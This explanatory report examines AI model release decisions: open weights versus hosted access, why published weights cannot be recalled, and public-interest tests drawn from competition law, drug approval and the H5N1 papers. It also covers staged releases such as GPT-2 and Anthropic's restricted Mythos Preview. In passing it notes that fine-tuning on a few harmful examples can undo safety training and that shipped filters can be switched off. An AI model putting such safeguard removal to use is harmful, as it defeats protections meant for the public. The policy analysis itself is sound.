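# The public interest in decisions to release AI models: claims, tests and evidence

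## What is decided when an AI model is released?

A release decision settles who may use an AI model, how they can access it, and how much control the developer keeps afterwards. Companies and governments often defend these decisions as being in the public interest, whether the company offers the model as a free download, sells it only to approved customers, or keeps it to itself. Because the same justification is used for opposite choices, judging any of them requires knowing what control the developer has given up and what it has kept.

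### Weights, services and safeguards

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, which then hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as defining how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch.

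Most users never obtain a model's weights. They have hosted access, which means they type into a website or an app, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. Programmers can also have their own software send requests through an API (application programming interface). In both cases, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Structured access means deliberately using that control to screen users, monitor what they do and cut some of them off.

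Developers build some safeguards against harmful use into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards surround the model, such as filters on questions and answers, limits on the number of requests, and logs that reveal a pattern of abuse. These surrounding measures work only while requests pass through the developer's machines. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but anyone who has the file can switch the filter off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are released, and that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it.

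Open weights are model weights that anyone may download. An open-weight release includes less than an "open source" one, although news reports often use the terms interchangeably. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the training. By that standard, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, the best-known Chinese model families, are open-weight but not open source.

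### From internal use to unrestricted download

The usual classification of release options comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The paper sorts systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. The table below uses those levels and adds who holds which power at each.

| Option | Who can monitor use | Who can modify the model | Who can withdraw it | Who can audit it |
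|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer's own staff |
| Staged release | Developer, until weights go out | Developer, until weights go out | Developer can halt the next step, but cannot take back weights already out | Chosen partners first, then a wider group |
| Hosted access | Developer | Developer | Developer | Users, by asking questions and reading answers |
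| API access | Developer | Developer; users too, where the service offers fine-tuning | Developer | Outside researchers, with larger and more systematic tests |
| Downloadable weights | Nobody across all copies | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Nobody | Anyone with a copy and the hardware, including the model's internals |
| Fully open | Nobody across all copies | As above, with the means to repeat the training | Nobody | As above, with the training data and code |

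Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it is a schedule, while the other levels describe how available a model is at a given time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and by the end anyone could download the model. In 2026 Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first had vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3, then opened API access, and released the weights last. When the early recipients are people who protect systems, the period before public release is a defender-first window.

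Developers also choose whether to gate a release, which means selecting who can have access. Gating works reasonably well for a service because the developer can revoke an account. Solaiman considers it unreliable for downloads because researchers share files with one another, though it still makes the model harder to obtain.

The main divide in the table is between API access and downloadable weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can do when it provides a model through an API: update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use and shut the model down. Once the weights have been downloaded, the developer can do none of these and has to rely on the licence. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to the model once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert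 notes that courts have not tested many such terms, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A licence can bind a company that can be found and has something to lose, but it does not physically prevent anyone from running the model.

Hosting a model lets its developer keep control of it but limits outside scrutiny. People who can only query the model cannot examine its internals, which much of the research on how models work requires. A developer can reduce this conflict by giving auditors full access before any release, but it then chooses the auditors.

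### Weights, capabilities and findings

People who argue publicly about "releasing" a model often treat as one decision three that a developer can make separately. For example, a company that has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software can publish the weights, offer flaw-finding as a service to everyone or to a few, or keep the model private and publish what it learned, either the flaws or its training method.

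A developer that offers a model as a hosted service can adjust how much of its capability to release. It can let one customer search for software flaws and refuse another, or allow the search for flaws but block the writing of attacks. For example, Moonshot notes in its launch announcement for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) that when it tested rival models on one in-house coding benchmark, 10% of the tasks ran into the "cyber guard" on OpenAI's hosted model GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the guard, the model could presumably have attempted those tasks. A developer that publishes weights cannot be selective in this way, because everyone who downloads them, including malware writers, gets the same file.

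Publishing findings about a model is separate from releasing the model. Solaiman distinguishes access to the model itself from the material that helps outsiders analyse its risks (documentation, evaluation results) and the material that helps them build a copy (training code, settings, a technical paper). A company can publish a full risk evaluation of a model that outsiders will never run, or publish weights while saying almost nothing about how it made them. Findings also carry risks, and nobody can recall them either. But a report of one software flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed the fix, whereas a model that finds flaws can be used on other programs.

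An argument for one of these decisions therefore does not automatically support the others. If the benefit is repaired software, a service for maintainers or a list of flaws might be enough. But a hospital that wants to analyse records that may not leave the building needs a copy of the model that runs on its premises.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer controls where a hosted model is available, but anyone who has saved a published model can keep their copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual malicious users. More determined users can still find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. Faults are also harder to fix after publication. The operator of a hosted model can fix a fault for all users at once, while the publisher of open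 weights can only offer a corrected version, which users may not adopt.

There is little dispute that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" once weights are released. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional", and their agreement counts for more than most because Z.AI itself publishes open weights. A developer that waits can still release the weights later, but waiting deprives everyone who would have used the model in the meantime.

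A developer can recall a closed model only if its weights have not leaked. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later. Withdrawing a service also ends only future use of the model, so an attack program that somebody has already written with its help would still exist.

The permanence that prevents a developer from stopping an attacker also benefits honest users. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that a local copy guarantees continued access to the same version of a model. A laboratory that has built its work on downloaded weights can keep using them even if the supplier changes or retires the model.

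### Why a download does not guarantee use

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish making a model available, which is determined by the release, from making it accessible, which depends on the user. Users must be able to obtain and pay for the hardware, they need the skill or a usable interface, and the model must do what they need, for instance in their language. Effective access is the ability to use a model in practice, which takes hardware, skill, money and permission.

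The hardware alone makes the largest models expensive to run. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. These then cost about $25,000 each, for a total of at least $200,000 before servers, electricity and staff. The figure for DeepSeek v3 was at least $256,000.

Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported its launch on July 16, 2026, the day it happened. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely on sale. Anyone could use K3 at once through Moonshot's website, apps and API. Moonshot released the weights eleven days later, on July 27, in a file that Willison (2026) found to be 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running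 the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. At the early 2025 price of an H100, 64 chips would cost $1.6 million, but this figure gives only the order of magnitude because prices change and other chips would also work.

K3 can run on less hardware than Moonshot recommends, though that hardware is still priced for institutions. AMD, a chipmaker, ran it on eight of its MI355X processors and said it was not aiming for peak performance. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) concludes that for those without such infrastructure, a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable". It proposes recording four dates for every release: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of weights, and the date when a particular group can use the model. For K3, the first two fall on July 16 and the third on July 27. The fourth differs for each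 group of users, and most claims about wide access depend on it.

This hardware barrier holds back attackers as well as honest users, though unevenly. Sophisticated adversaries, meaning states and well-funded groups that can seek alternatives when a developer restricts access, can afford the machines. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and do harm mainly because a tool is easy to get, so they mostly can't afford them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But they add that a capable team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered version, which others can then run without doing that work themselves. Smaller derivatives also lower the barrier. DeepSeek released reduced versions of its reasoning model R1, and the 8-billion-parameter one fits on a personal computer.

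Companies with data centres can also run the weights and sell access. For many users, the main practical effect of a release like K3's is probably a choice of suppliers, each of which sets its own safeguards. Moonshot was already preparing the rollout with such companies at launch.

### What a public-interest claim compares

The right comparison for the release of K3's weights is a world in which K3 existed only as a service, not a world without K3. On July 16, a small clinic could already use K3 through Moonshot's API, at $3 per million tokens of fresh input (a token is a word or part of one) and $15 per million tokens of output. When Moonshot released the weights on July 27, the clinic could download them but not run them. A large hospital with its own computing centre could now use the model without sending patient records to anyone, which the API had not allowed.

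That comparison world, called the counterfactual, is what would have happened under the alternative decision. It includes any substitutes, meaning other models or methods that would have given the user an adequate version of the same capability. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. The idea is standard in the field, but Zhang warns that analysts often struggle to agree on the baseline.

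Public benefit is an improvement in people's lives, including those who never use the model, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Demand for access is the willingness to download, use, pay for or campaign for a model. Demand is much easier to observe than benefit, because platforms count downloads and companies count revenue. But a million downloads could come from people whose lives the model improved or from people who switched from a model that served them equally well.

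A developer that says publishing a model's weights is in the public interest has not yet told outsiders much. It might mean access to the weights themselves or only to the model's capability. It might be comparing the release with a hosted service or with no release at all, and counting everyone who could download the file or only the far smaller number who can run it. What would the developer have to specify, and what would others have to be able to measure, before anyone could check the claim?

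## What does "the public interest" mean, and how is it made into a test?

A developer that appeals to the public interest first has to say what it means by the phrase. Philosophers and scholars of public administration have argued about this for decades, and have given three main kinds of answer: the sum of everyone's individual interests, the interests that all members of the public share, or whatever a fair procedure decides. People who use different definitions can agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether it served the public interest.

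### Three meanings of the phrase

The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, explains that on this view an analyst judges a policy by estimating how it affects each person's welfare and adding up the effects. The total depends on how much each person gains or loses, as well as how many people do. If a release is worth $1 each to a million people and costs a thousand others $2,000 each, the net result is a loss of $1 million, although far more people gain than lose.

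Adding up welfare requires a common scale, and money is an imperfect one. Bozeman argues in *Public Values and Public Interest* (2007) that economic measures alone often fail to value social choices adequately. In a case study of genetically modified crops, he questions whether cheaper food is enough to justify growing them. Galston (2007), in *An old debate renewed*, describes how economists came to reject comparisons between one person's welfare and another's, and fell back on approving a policy only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any public decision passes this test. A looser rule approves a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the losers remain worse off if nobody compensates them. The philosopher Virginia Held raised a deeper objection in *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970), arguing that if the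 starting distribution is very unjust, it may be in the public interest for some people to lose.

Asking people to rank the options avoids measuring welfare, but the rankings may not combine into an answer. Suppose three groups of equal size disagree about a model. Researchers prefer published weights to a hosted service, and a hosted service to withholding the model. Software maintainers prefer the service, then withholding, then published weights. The third group prefers withholding, but would rather see everyone have the weights than leave one company in control. Two groups out of three then prefer weights to a service, two prefer a service to withholding, and two prefer withholding to weights. Boot uses a cycle like this to illustrate the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting method meeting a few basic conditions can always turn individual rankings of three or more options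 into a consistent collective one.

The classic defence of the second meaning, shared interests, is Brian Barry's *The Public Interest* (1964). For Barry, a policy is in someone's interest if it increases their opportunities to get what they want. People can therefore be wrong about their own interests, because they may support a policy that will narrow their opportunities, so a campaign for access to a model is only weak evidence that access would benefit the campaigners. Barry also treats every claim about interests as a comparison between policies, and warns that almost anything looks good next to a bad enough alternative, as unemployment does next to nuclear war.

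Few policies leave everybody better off overall, so Barry separates the roles that people occupy. He counts a policy as in the public interest if it benefits everyone in the one role they all share, as members of the public. A journalist may lose sources if a tribunal can force journalists to name them, but gains, as a member of the public, from any improvement in national security. In Boot's example of pollution control, a factory owner may lose more in profits than he gains in health, but he still shares everyone else's interest in clean air. In a later paper, *The Public Interest*, Boot (2024) proposes that something is in the public interest if it increases people's opportunities to achieve the permissible ends they share as equal members of the public.

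Held objected that Barry's approach gives no role to people's net interests, which are what they have reason to act on. *The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973) offers the partial reply that someone who loses from one policy of this kind will probably gain from others, so the losses tend to balance out over a long series. But if each policy benefits people roughly in proportion to the wealth they already have, the inequalities add up. A series of open-weight releases that mainly benefited owners of expensive accelerators would be an example.

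On the third meaning, the public interest is whatever emerges from a fair process, which could be a contest between interest groups or a debate in which people must give reasons that others could accept. Barry cites a formula by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet that supports voting when people share an interest and disagree only about how to serve it. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and each of 1,000 voters is right 51% of the time. If 510 vote one way and 490 the other, the odds that the majority is right are (0.51/0.49)^20, or about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. With 10,000 voters and a majority of 5,100 to 4,900, the probability rises to 99.97%. The argument requires voters to judge independently and answer the same question, so it fails when each votes for a separate private interest.

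Boot finds the procedural view circular. Its defenders want participants to aim at the public interest, but they define the public interest as whatever the participants decide. Galston adds that people can't choose a procedure without first making some judgement about the principles and goods at stake.

An invented example shows how the three meanings can give different answers about the same model. The public consists of 1,000 people, and a company has a model that finds flaws in software. Compared with withholding the model, publishing its weights gives 900 people a net gain of 10 units each, but criminals use it to attack the payment system that everyone relies on, and the other 100 people lose 60 units each. The total gain is 3,000 units (9,000 minus 6,000). Giving access only to the payment system's maintainers makes the system safer, which is worth 2 units to each of the 1,000 people,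 or 2,000 in total. If the public interest means the largest total gain, the company should publish the weights. If it means the interests people share as members of the public, the company should restrict access, because that protects the payment system. On the procedural view, neither option is in the public interest until a legitimate body has heard both groups and decided, and that body might choose to withhold the model.

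We may not need to pick one meaning. According to Galston, the philosopher Wayne Leys, who surveyed 75 lawyers, philosophers and social scientists with Charner Perry, wondered why anyone had to choose. *Pursuing the public interest*, from New Zealand's Public Service Commission, similarly advises officials to draw on several views and reconcile them. For release decisions, an analyst could use shared interests to decide which effects count as public and sums to estimate their size. A fair procedure would still have to settle who decides when those considerations conflict.

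### Is the phrase empty?

In the 1950s and 1960s, several leading American political scientists argued that the phrase "the public interest" has no useful content. Galston reports that Glendon Schubert found no theory of the public interest "worthy of the name". Frank Sorauf, who had reviewed the debate in *The Public Interest Reconsidered* (1957), dismissed the discussion as "semantic chaos". Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom thought the phrase often means only the speaker's own view of a desirable policy.

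Barry replied that people can use a concept correctly and still explain it badly, so confused theories do not prove that the concept is confused. He also found that one sceptic, J.D.B. Miller, had built his conclusion into his definition. Miller defined an interest as a concern that a group of people actually share, then observed that whole societies rarely share one. On Barry's definition, opposition to a policy does not show that it is against the public interest, because the opponents may be mistaken or may be protecting a special interest. The philosopher Richard Flathman made a practical argument, that anyone who gave up the phrase would have to deal with the same problems under another name. Many American statutes instruct regulators to act "in the public interest", and the regulators have to do something to comply.

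The sceptics seem to be right about the phrase on its own. If a company says only that releasing a model is in the public interest, no observation could prove it wrong. Hospital records could, however, disprove a more specific claim, such as that publishing the weights reduced successful attacks on hospitals compared with offering the same model as a service.

### Public goods are something else

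Economists use "public good" in a technical sense that is easy to confuse with the public interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* explains that a public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can supply it to one person while keeping it from the rest. National defence is the standard example. Private companies tend to supply too little of such goods because people can benefit from them without paying.

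Published weights come close to this definition. Copying the file takes nothing away from anyone who already has it, and the developer can no longer exclude people. But the chips needed to run the model are a private good, and so is time on a hosted service. More importantly, a good can meet the definition without helping anyone. Published malware, for example, is also non-rival and non-excludable. Conversely, a company could serve the public interest by selling a service to a few hundred software maintainers, if their repairs protect everyone who uses the software. The economic concept gives a reason to subsidise useful open models, but somebody first has to show that they are useful.

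### Australia's net public benefit test

Competition law normally stops rival businesses from agreeing on prices or dividing up customers. In Australia, they can ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) to authorise an agreement, which exempts it from the ban. Australia's note in the OECD's *Out-of-Market Efficiencies in Competition Enforcement* (2023) says the ACCC can do this only if the conduct is unlikely to lessen competition substantially, or if it is likely to bring a benefit to the public that outweighs the detriment to the public. For the conduct that the law treats most strictly, including cartels, only the second test is available, according to Australian Competition Law's *Authorisation and notification*.

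The ACCC's *Guidelines for Authorisation of Conduct (non-merger)* (2017) require applicants to make the case for authorisation. The ACCC compares the likely future with the conduct to the likely future without it. Comparing the present with the past would credit an agreement with improvements that were coming anyway. The law firm Mallesons calls the future without the conduct the counterfactual, against which the ACCC assesses both benefits and detriments. The commission lists these, quantifies them where it can, and weighs them. It may refuse authorisation even when applicants pass the test, and it can attach conditions and time limits when it approves.

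For example, in March 2020, as shoppers emptied shelves at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the ACCC gave supermarkets interim authorisation to coordinate supply to keep food in stores. Without the agreement, the chains would have competed for the same scarce stock. The ACCC did not let them agree on retail prices, the form of cooperation most likely to harm customers.

The test depends heavily on judgement. The competition tribunal that hears appeals from the ACCC has interpreted "public benefit" to include anything of value to the community generally. Tanwar (2023), in *Rethinking Green Antitrust*, notes that critics object to this breadth and to the "values-based judgment" it involves. The public in this test is the Australian public. For merger authorisations, the statutory text on Australian Competition Law lists a significant increase in exports, and the replacement of imports with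 domestic products, as benefits that the ACCC must count. It does not weigh foreign producers' lost sales against those benefits.

Comparing two futures in this way works well for AI releases, but other parts of the system do not. The ACCC deals with identifiable firms in one country, which must stop the conduct when their authorisation expires. Published weights can be downloaded by people anywhere, and a time limit on publication would not affect their copies. Australian applicants carry the burden of proof because they need permission to do something that is already banned. Publishing weights is generally lawful unless a specific rule forbids it, so a developer usually has nobody to apply to.

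### The US drug regulator's framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. By law, a company must provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug works, and the FDA must conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended use. In *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the agency explains to companies how it considers benefits, risks and ways of managing risk before and after a drug goes on sale.

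FDA reviewers consider four subjects: the disease, the existing treatments, the new drug's benefit, and its risks and how to manage them. For each, they record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then explain their overall judgement in prose, without using a formula to turn the entries into a score. The context can change the verdict, since a side effect that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal cancer that has no other treatment.

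The framework also openly addresses the uncertainty that inevitably remains when the FDA decides on a drug, for instance about rare but serious side effects or long-term effectiveness. The agency can respond by requiring label warnings, restrictions on use or further studies. GMP News, in *FDA issues final Guidance on Benefit-Risk Assessment*, adds that companies should report a potentially serious safety concern promptly and not wait for the next periodic update.

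Review can be slow even for a regulator with strong powers. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, through an accelerated route that required a further trial. That trial found no benefit, but doctors could prescribe the drug until the agency withdrew its approval in 2023.

The comparison between drug approval and the release of model weights fails in several ways. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use in a stated group of patients, while a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. People who take a drug receive its benefits and bear most of its risks, but the victim of an attack planned with a model may never have used one. Attackers change their methods in response to defences, so a measurement made before a release may not hold afterwards. A company can often win approval by showing that its drug beats a placebo rather than existing treatments. That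 test would be too weak for a model release, where much of the argument is about substitutes.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

The third case is the closest to releasing model weights because it concerned information that nobody could take back once it was published. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

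The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It feared misuse and thought officials could pass the full methods privately to scientists who needed them. The researchers paused their experiments the following month. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

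On March 30, 2012 the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes. The board explained that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that Fouchier's made clearer that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. It added that knowing the mutations might help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in the wild, and that nobody had found a workable way to share the full details only with selected scientists, partly because of export-control and freedom-of-information laws. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

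The board's reversal was reasonable insofar as it responded to new information. Its original advice depended on a restricted channel that turned out not to exist, so the realistic alternative to publication had changed. But the evidence of benefit was still a forecast of better surveillance, and part of the evidence on risk came from a classified briefing. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome they wanted, and outsiders had no good way to judge whether he was right.

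Releasing a model differs from publishing the flu papers in two main ways. A developer can't remove one dangerous ability from a model's weights as reliably as an editor can remove a method from a paper and leave the conclusion. Readers of the flu papers also needed a laboratory, materials and considerable skill to do any harm, whereas a model can supply some of that skill and help with many tasks that its developer never considered.

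### Six elements of a usable test

The three cases suggest six things that a test of the public interest has to include. The table shows how each case handled them.

| Element | Australian authorisation | US drug approval | H5N1 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named public | People in Australia | Patients with a stated condition | Never defined |
| Counterfactual | The future without the conduct | A control group, with existing treatments as context | Publication without the methods |
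| Standard of evidence | Likely benefit that outweighs likely detriment | Substantial evidence from well-controlled studies | Expert judgement |
| Burden of proof | Applicants | Manufacturer | Never settled |
| Published reasons | A written decision | Reviews of approved drugs | Public statements, with some evidence secret |
| Conditions for review | Time limits, conditions, revocation | Further studies, new warnings, withdrawal | Possible only before publication |

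Deciding who counts as the public is harder for a release of model weights than for an Australian cartel. Galston holds that the public interest concerns a particular political community, not humanity as a whole. A government can reasonably put its own citizens first, but people in other countries can download the weights too, so anyone who claims a national benefit should also state how the release affects people elsewhere.

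A release should be compared with the best alternative that was actually available. For Kimi K3, that could be continuing to offer only the hosted service, or publishing the weights some months later. The H5N1 board's experience shows the risk of comparing a release with a form of restricted access that nobody can provide.

A developer can't be certain that a release is in the public interest, or run a controlled trial of the whole internet, but it can say in advance which measurements would support that claim and which would count against it. It seems sensible to ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would be severe and permanent, though delay also harms people who would have benefited from the release.

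Legislators should decide whether the law requires a company to justify publishing a model's weights. But a company that claims it is releasing or withholding a model for the public's benefit should bear the burden of proof, because it made the claim and usually has the best information. Its published reasons should let outsiders follow how it weighed the benefits and risks. If some details are too dangerous to publish, independent reviewers can check them in private.

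Someone using these elements to make a claim about K3 might say that publishing its weights, compared with offering it only as a service, allowed hospitals in certain countries to analyse patient records on their own premises, and that diagnoses became faster by a stated amount. They would also report what happened to fraud and cyberattacks over the same period, who collected the data, and which result would lead Moonshot to handle its next model differently. Other people could then check whether the claim was true.

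Review transfers least well of these elements. Because nobody can recall published weights, a later review can change only future decisions, such as whether to release the next model or how much help to give defenders. A developer that wants a review to affect the current release has to complete the review before publishing the weights.

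## Does releasing a model in stages protect anyone?

Releasing a model in stages gives its developer time to study it before the one irreversible step. Other people benefit from the delay only if someone uses it to learn something that changes the decision or to fix weaknesses that attackers would otherwise exploit. OpenAI delayed a release for safety reasons in 2019, as did Anthropic and Z.ai in 2026, and the three companies used the time quite differently.

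### GPT-2's nine months

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its results, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

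OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters at once, then one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, which Commey counts as 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research institutions received the full model before the public did. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its output.

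The Cornell work had the clearest bearing on the final decision. OpenAI reported in November that people rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, from the 774-million version at 6.72, and from the full model at 6.91. The full model had twice as many parameters as the 774-million version but scored only 0.19 higher, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Staged release worked as intended here, because the comparison measured what the next model would add to the one already public.

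The other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, which showed that extremists could do the same, though not that any had. After nine months of study, defenders still had no reliable way to spot the model's output. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but in August it had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts come from a machine, and that a detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so people wrote more than four in five of the flagged posts.

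OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse" by November. It had seen people discuss spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported findings from forums where people discuss fraud, malware and misinformation. Researchers monitoring these forums found a lot of discussion of misuse after GPT-2's first release, fewer experiments, and no successful deployments. The discussion rose and fell with press coverage. Professional threat analysts consulted about state-backed groups saw no discernible change in those groups' operations.

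Either the delay kept a dangerous tool from attackers, or attackers had little use for the tool. The 2020 paper supports the second explanation. It appeared about six months after anyone could download the full model, and its researchers had still seen no successful misuse. If that explanation is right, the delay prevented little harm. But forum posts would not show misuse by people who kept quiet about it, and researchers would not have detected misuse if the synthetic text passed for human writing.

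The delay also depended on other people's restraint. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times GPT-2's size. None had published a model of GPT-2's full size, and some had deliberately copied the staged approach. Others released larger models in the autumn, so the delay no longer kept the capability from anyone who looked elsewhere. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, explaining that it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

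Outsiders mostly criticised the way OpenAI presented its decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the debate was important but objected to hints about dangers without evidence. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released its own language model in stages. He applauded the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

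### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Seven years later, a developer had much stronger evidence of danger. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, or software flaws that an attacker can use. Within weeks it had found thousands that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

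Before offering a comparable model to the public, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. In May it said that no company, including Anthropic, had yet built strong enough safeguards. It also expected rivals to develop similar models soon, so withholding the model could only delay the danger.

To use that time, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model through hosted services. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that,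 for most of these, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The public later got a version of the capability. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company developed its Fable models, which anyone can buy, to offer Mythos-level ability with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Mythos itself is still restricted to vetted organisations.

### Flaws found, fixed and installed

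When Anthropic published its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) on May 22, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no overall figure for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

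The records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks each possible flaw from when the model first flags it to its repair. The earlier figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and a copy of the dashboard from May.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
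|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Known to have the patch installed on users' machines | No figure | No figure |

Most of the candidates are probably real, since outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94%. But there is a limit to how fast people can check, report and repair flaws. Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, while the number without one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

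In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still within the 90 days they customarily get before a finder publishes a flaw, some fixes are not announced, and the volunteers who maintain much of this software were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By late August, the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have been unpatched. That percentage is rough, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that the company later found many duplicate reports and stopped counting them. The figure still suggests that overload was a bigger cause than timing.

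A patch protects only the people who have installed it. Anthropic counts a flaw as "patched upstream" once the maintainers have released a repair, and warns that users may not have widely installed it. Firefox updates itself by default, so Mozilla's repairs probably reached most users quickly. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but a device stays exposed until its manufacturer adopts the new version and somebody installs it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published repair to work out the flaw.

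In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He objected that almost none of the flaws found had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, because publishing them would help attackers. It instead publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later confirm that it did not alter the record. This partly answers Schneier's objection, but outsiders can't tell from a fingerprint whether a patch reached anyone.

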